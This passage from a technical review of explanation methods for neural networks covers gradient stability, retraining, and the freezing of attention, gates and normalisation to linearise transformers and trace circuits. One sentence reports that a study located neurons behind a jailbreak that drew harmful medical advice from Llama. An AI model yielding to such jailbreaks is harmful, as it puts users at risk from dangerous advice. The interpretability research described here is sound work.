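| Relative output stability, Imagenette (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
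| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

Smoothing recovered part of the lost output stability on FashionMNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian smoothing, the ordinary network still had the best score on every dataset. Other filters sometimes did better. A median filter, for example, lowered the FashionMNIST score to 10.01. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the images, the smoothed networks' maps changed least, especially on Imagenette.

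The loss of accuracy is hard to justify for the sake of explanations alone. On Imagenette, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 33.4%, while accuracy on adversarial examples rose only from 1.6% to 13.5%.

When asked which of the three maps was most comprehensible, 58% of the students picked the smoothed network's map, 27% the adversarially trained network's and 15% the ordinary network's. But they were judging how the maps looked, and had no way to check whether the maps described the networks correctly. They also reported more trust in the classifications of networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate, so a clear map can evidently raise confidence in a worse classifier.

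### When retraining is no answer

All these methods produce a new network. If a bank's model turned down a loan application last month, the applicant needs an explanation of that model, and the coefficients of a retrained version would describe a different one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that once a model exists, explaining it after training may be the only option. Retraining is also unsuitable for an auditor who can only query a company's model, and for an engineer looking for the cause of a fault, because it might remove the fault or replace it with another.

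The retrained network is only a surrogate when used to explain the old one, even if both are equally accurate. Two digit classifiers that are each 98% accurate can disagree on up to 4% of images, and the two Caltech-256 networks could in principle disagree on more than a third. Even when the old and new networks make the same prediction, they may do so for different reasons, because ROLL works by exploiting the fact that networks with the same accuracy can have very different gradients.

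Retraining for stable gradients makes sense before deployment, because the retrained network will then be the one that makes the decisions. For a small network on tabular data, training with ROLL or a linear witness may reduce accuracy only slightly or not at all. But the penalties apply to the training data, so the margin for each new applicant, or the fit of the linear model around that applicant, still needs checking.

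## Transformers and other networks that are not piecewise linear

A ReLU network's coefficients are exact throughout a linear region. Transformers such as current language models have no such regions, so their ordinary gradient only approximates the effect of changing the input. Holding some internal quantities fixed still gives linear coefficients that exactly reproduce a transformer's output at a single input. These coefficients differ from the ordinary gradient, and reproducing the output at one input does not guarantee that they predict the effect of changing that input.

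### Where the curvature comes from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector called an embedding. Each layer updates these vectors first with attention, which moves information between tokens, and then with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The model also normalises the vectors along the way. Finally, it converts the last token's vector, the output embedding, into one logit for each possible next token.

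The MLPs in transformers mostly use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Swish is $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$, where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and GELU is $x\,\Phi(x)$. SwiGLU, which Llama 3 uses, computes $\text{Swish}(Wx) \otimes Zx$, where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

For token $j$, attention computes a weighted sum over the tokens $i$,

$$\sum_i A_{ji}\, V x_i,$$

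where $V$ is a fixed matrix. The weights $A_{ji}$ come from a softmax of products between token vectors, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another. Normalisation divides each vector by a measure of its own size. Putting ReLU back into the MLPs would therefore not make a transformer piecewise linear.

A network built from these smooth parts is an analytic function. An analytic function that is linear on any small patch of inputs is linear everywhere, so such a transformer has no linear regions. The error in the gradient's predictions starts with the smallest step and at first typically grows with the square of the step size. There is no margin to compute, so only testing those predictions at the relevant scale can show how far the gradient is usable.

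### Freezing the curved parts

Swish multiplies $x$ by the sigmoid of $x$, which is 0.731 at $x = 1$. Holding the sigmoid at this value gives a linear function, $0.731x$, that exactly matches the curved function at $x = 1$. The true derivative of Swish there is 0.928, which is larger than the linear function's slope because raising $x$ also raises the sigmoid.

The table compares the frozen line with the tangent, which has the true slope and an intercept of $-0.197$.

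| Input | Swish | Tangent | Frozen line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0.731$ | $0.731$ | $0.731$ |
| $1.1$ | $0.825$ | $0.824$ | $0.804$ |
| $0$ | $0$ | $-0.197$ | $0$ |

For the step to 1.1, the frozen line underestimates the change in output by 22%, and the tangent by less than 2%. For the step to 0, only the frozen line is exact. The frozen slope is the average slope between 0 and the input, so it measures the input's contribution relative to zero better than it predicts the effect of a slight increase.

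The other curved parts work the same way. Attention becomes a fixed weighted sum if its weights are held at their values for one text, and normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant if its divisor is held fixed. However, frozen normalisation can badly mispredict how the output changes when the input changes. If the input vector doubles in length, the frozen version predicts an output twice as large, but the real output stays almost exactly the same.

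Where the network multiplies two functions of the input, the coefficients also depend on which function we freeze. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ equals 6 at $(2, 3)$. Freezing $x_1$ at 2 gives $2x_2$, with coefficients $(0, 2)$, while freezing $x_2$ at 3 gives $3x_1$, with coefficients $(3, 0)$.

| Treatment | Coefficients | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze $x_1$ | $(0, 2)$ | $0 + 6$ |
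| Freeze $x_2$ | $(3, 0)$ | $6 + 0$ |
| Freeze neither, halve the gradient | $(1.5, 1)$ | $3 + 3$ |

All three reproduce the output exactly, but they divide it among the features in completely different ways. The true gradient is $(3, 2)$, whose contributions add up to 12.

### Exact reconstruction of language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied freezing to whole language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The method leaves the forward pass alone, so the model's predictions don't change. It uses PyTorch's `detach` function to treat the gates, attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants during differentiation. Many of these models have no biases in their linear layers, so no intercept remains. The result is one matrix $J_i$ for each input token, and the output embedding is

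$$y = \sum_i J_i x_i.$$

In Llama 3.2 3B, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Computing all the matrices for eight tokens took about ten seconds.

The largest model was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The relative error of the rebuilt output was around $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision and $10^{-3}$ at 16-bit. In a later version of the paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the error fell below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit arithmetic for models up to Qwen 3 14B, so it was mostly due to rounding.

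Golden then used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions. The matrix maps the input direction in each pair to the output direction, and a singular value measures the strength of that mapping. Given the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicted "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "first", and their paired input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some unrelated words.

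A few directions dominated each matrix. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It equals 1 if there is only one direction. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B.

Golden states that the match holds only at the input that produced the matrices. A short distance away, the matrices would be "extremely different". The later version accordingly calls the models "pointwise" linear. Golden adds that the surrounding space matters less for text, because a model only receives the embeddings of real tokens. But for the same reason, the limitation is more serious for someone who wants to know what would happen if "Marin" were "Oakland". Replacing a word changes the input by a large amount, and the reconstruction does not show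 that the old matrices would predict the effect.

Exact reconstruction is in fact very easy to achieve. For any function $f$ and any non-zero input $x$, the matrix

$$\frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

gives exactly $f(x)$ when multiplied by $x$. It has a stable rank of 1 and its only output direction is the output itself, so it would decode to the predicted word. Yet it contains no information about how $f$ works. Golden's matrices contain more, because they come from the model's own weights, but neither the small error nor the low rank demonstrates this.

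Golden also found that the ordinary gradient does not reproduce the output, but that comparison leaves out the intercept. If the intercept were calculated by subtraction, as it is for a ReLU network, the gradient and intercept together would reproduce the output just as exactly.

A small steering experiment provides some evidence. Golden took the frozen matrices from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of a different text, and mixed the result into that layer. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B, writing about a trip to Arizona, invented a hiking trail with a similar name. These were pilot results with one example for each of three models. Because a matrix with a stable rank near 1 turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output direction, the experiment suggests that this direction represents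 the bridge, but it does not test the individual coefficients.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested frozen coefficients against real changes inside a model. They used sentences such as "After Ann and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Ann". For each sentence, they made a second version with the two names' roles swapped. Activation patching copies one component's activation from the second run into the first and measures the change in the difference between the two names' logits. This gives the true effect of copying that activation, but it takes a separate run for every component.

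An estimate that needs less computation multiplies the change in the component's activation by the gradient. RelP replaces the gradient with frozen coefficients, and for products of two functions it uses the halved version from the table above. Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with the true effects across 100 pairs of sentences. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimate had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, and RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better on the other seven models, which included versions of Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma2.

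The Swish example suggests why coefficients that are worse for tiny changes can be better here. A swap is a large change, so an average slope may describe it better than the slope at one point. But all the sentences came from a few templates, and the correlation would stay the same if every predicted effect were doubled. The result supports using RelP to find which components matter in this task, but it is weaker evidence that the sizes of its estimates are accurate.

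*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. It used the frozen coefficients to find influential MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B, then grouped and described them automatically. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the groups matched the steps that people had found by hand. *ADAG* also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that drew harmful medical advice from Llama, and the researchers could use these groups to steer the model.

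### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, used freezing to trace the steps between a prompt and its answer. The features it traces are internal to the network, unlike the input features of earlier sections, and often correspond to recognisable concepts. In a typical graph for the capital question, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which help to produce "Austin".

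Freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors leaves only the MLPs curved. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce their outputs using a small number of active features at a time. For one prompt, each feature's value before its activation threshold is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}.$$

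Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is its frozen linear effect on feature $t$. The graph shows these contributions as arrows.

The transcoder is only an approximation. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these nodes make the reconstruction exact. A poor transcoder would match the output as well as a good one, but its error nodes would be larger. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes that the graph explains the substitute model first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful to it.

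*Circuit-Diff* (2026) tested an out-of-date substitute by editing a single fact in a language model in each of 20 trials while keeping the old transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens instead of error nodes, fell by about 0.3. Completeness, a more lenient score, fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. Checking only whether the graph reproduced the output would not have revealed the problem.

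Interventions are a better test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence predicted by the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to image generators. The median correlation between its graphs and the effects of removing single sources was 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model.

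Ameisen and colleagues also compared the frozen substitute with the original model by disturbing both in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors are responsible, since the real ones would adjust to a disturbance.

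Some of this agreement comes from the design of the tests. In the comparison of disturbances, Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights in the original model too, so the comparison could not reveal errors caused by freezing them. They also note that experiments with frozen attention are nearly certain to confirm a direct effect of one feature on the next, so the informative test is whether the effects further along the chain appear as predicted.

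Freezing attention can remove the step that needs explaining. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but cannot show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter of the correct answer, but not how it determined which answer was correct.

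Graphs for similar prompts contain fairly stable sets of features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared graphs for five phrasings of the same request. The graphs shared more features than expected by chance, and individual features had consistent activation patterns, with stability scores above 0.90. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features behind concepts such as toxicity and found that the graphs shared a core set of features but differed outside it. The features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random ones. Neither result shows that the linear effects between features stay the same.

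A linear model can also be tested on how well it predicts changes in a network's output. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that a linear surrogate with only 32 dimensions closely reproduced how the output of GPT-2-large shifted when researchers added vectors at each layer. Agreement improved with the size of the language model. The surrogate applies only within a given context, but the result is evidence about how the network responds to changes, which reconstruction cannot provide.

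### Semantic Pullbacks

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, use frozen coefficients to explain image classifiers. They call the frozen coefficient vector for one output a pullback. The pullback differs from the gradient in a transformer but equals it in a ReLU network, because the mask there is constant around the input. Satkiewicz et al. therefore also soften the on/off decisions in networks with ReLU and max-pooling, but only in the backward pass, so the predictions don't change. For a ReLU unit with value $z$, they replace the mask entry of 0 or 1 with $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets the softness.

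This resembles the way SmoothGrad softens the mask, but it takes only one backward pass and treats the units as independent.

In the worked example, with $\tau = 0.6$ as in their experiments, the coefficients change from $(-2, 6)$ to $(0.16, 4.17)$ at $(1, 0.9)$ and from $(2, 2)$ to $(0.80, 3.89)$ at $(1, 1.1)$. The distance between the two explanations falls from 5.66 to 0.70, but the coefficient of $x_1$ at $(1, 0.9)$ now has the wrong sign for small changes.

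Satkiewicz and colleagues tested pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG, and a vision transformer, PVT. They did not soften attention in PVT, so the PVT results compare the gradient with plain freezing. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Network | Infidelity, gradient | Infidelity, pullback | Max-sensitivity, gradient | Max-sensitivity, pullback |
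|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 83.3 | 6.0 | 0.952 | 0.119 |
| VGG | 100.1 | 16.3 | 0.898 | 0.212 |
| PVT | 8.9 | 6.3 | 1.034 | 1.066 |

Softening made explanations of the convolutional networks much more stable and lowered their infidelity, which is their error in predicting changes in the output. Part of this drop may come from smaller coefficients, because infidelity depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their pattern. On the transformer, freezing lowered infidelity by about 30% but did not improve stability.

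Satkiewicz and colleagues also used pullbacks in place of gradients inside other methods, such as SmoothGrad. Across all methods, networks and five measures, pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in 7. Five of those seven were on the transformer, which provided only a third of the comparisons. With SmoothGrad's averaging, however, pullbacks had a lower max-sensitivity than gradients on the transformer (0.519 compared with 0.569). They have not tested pullbacks on language models.
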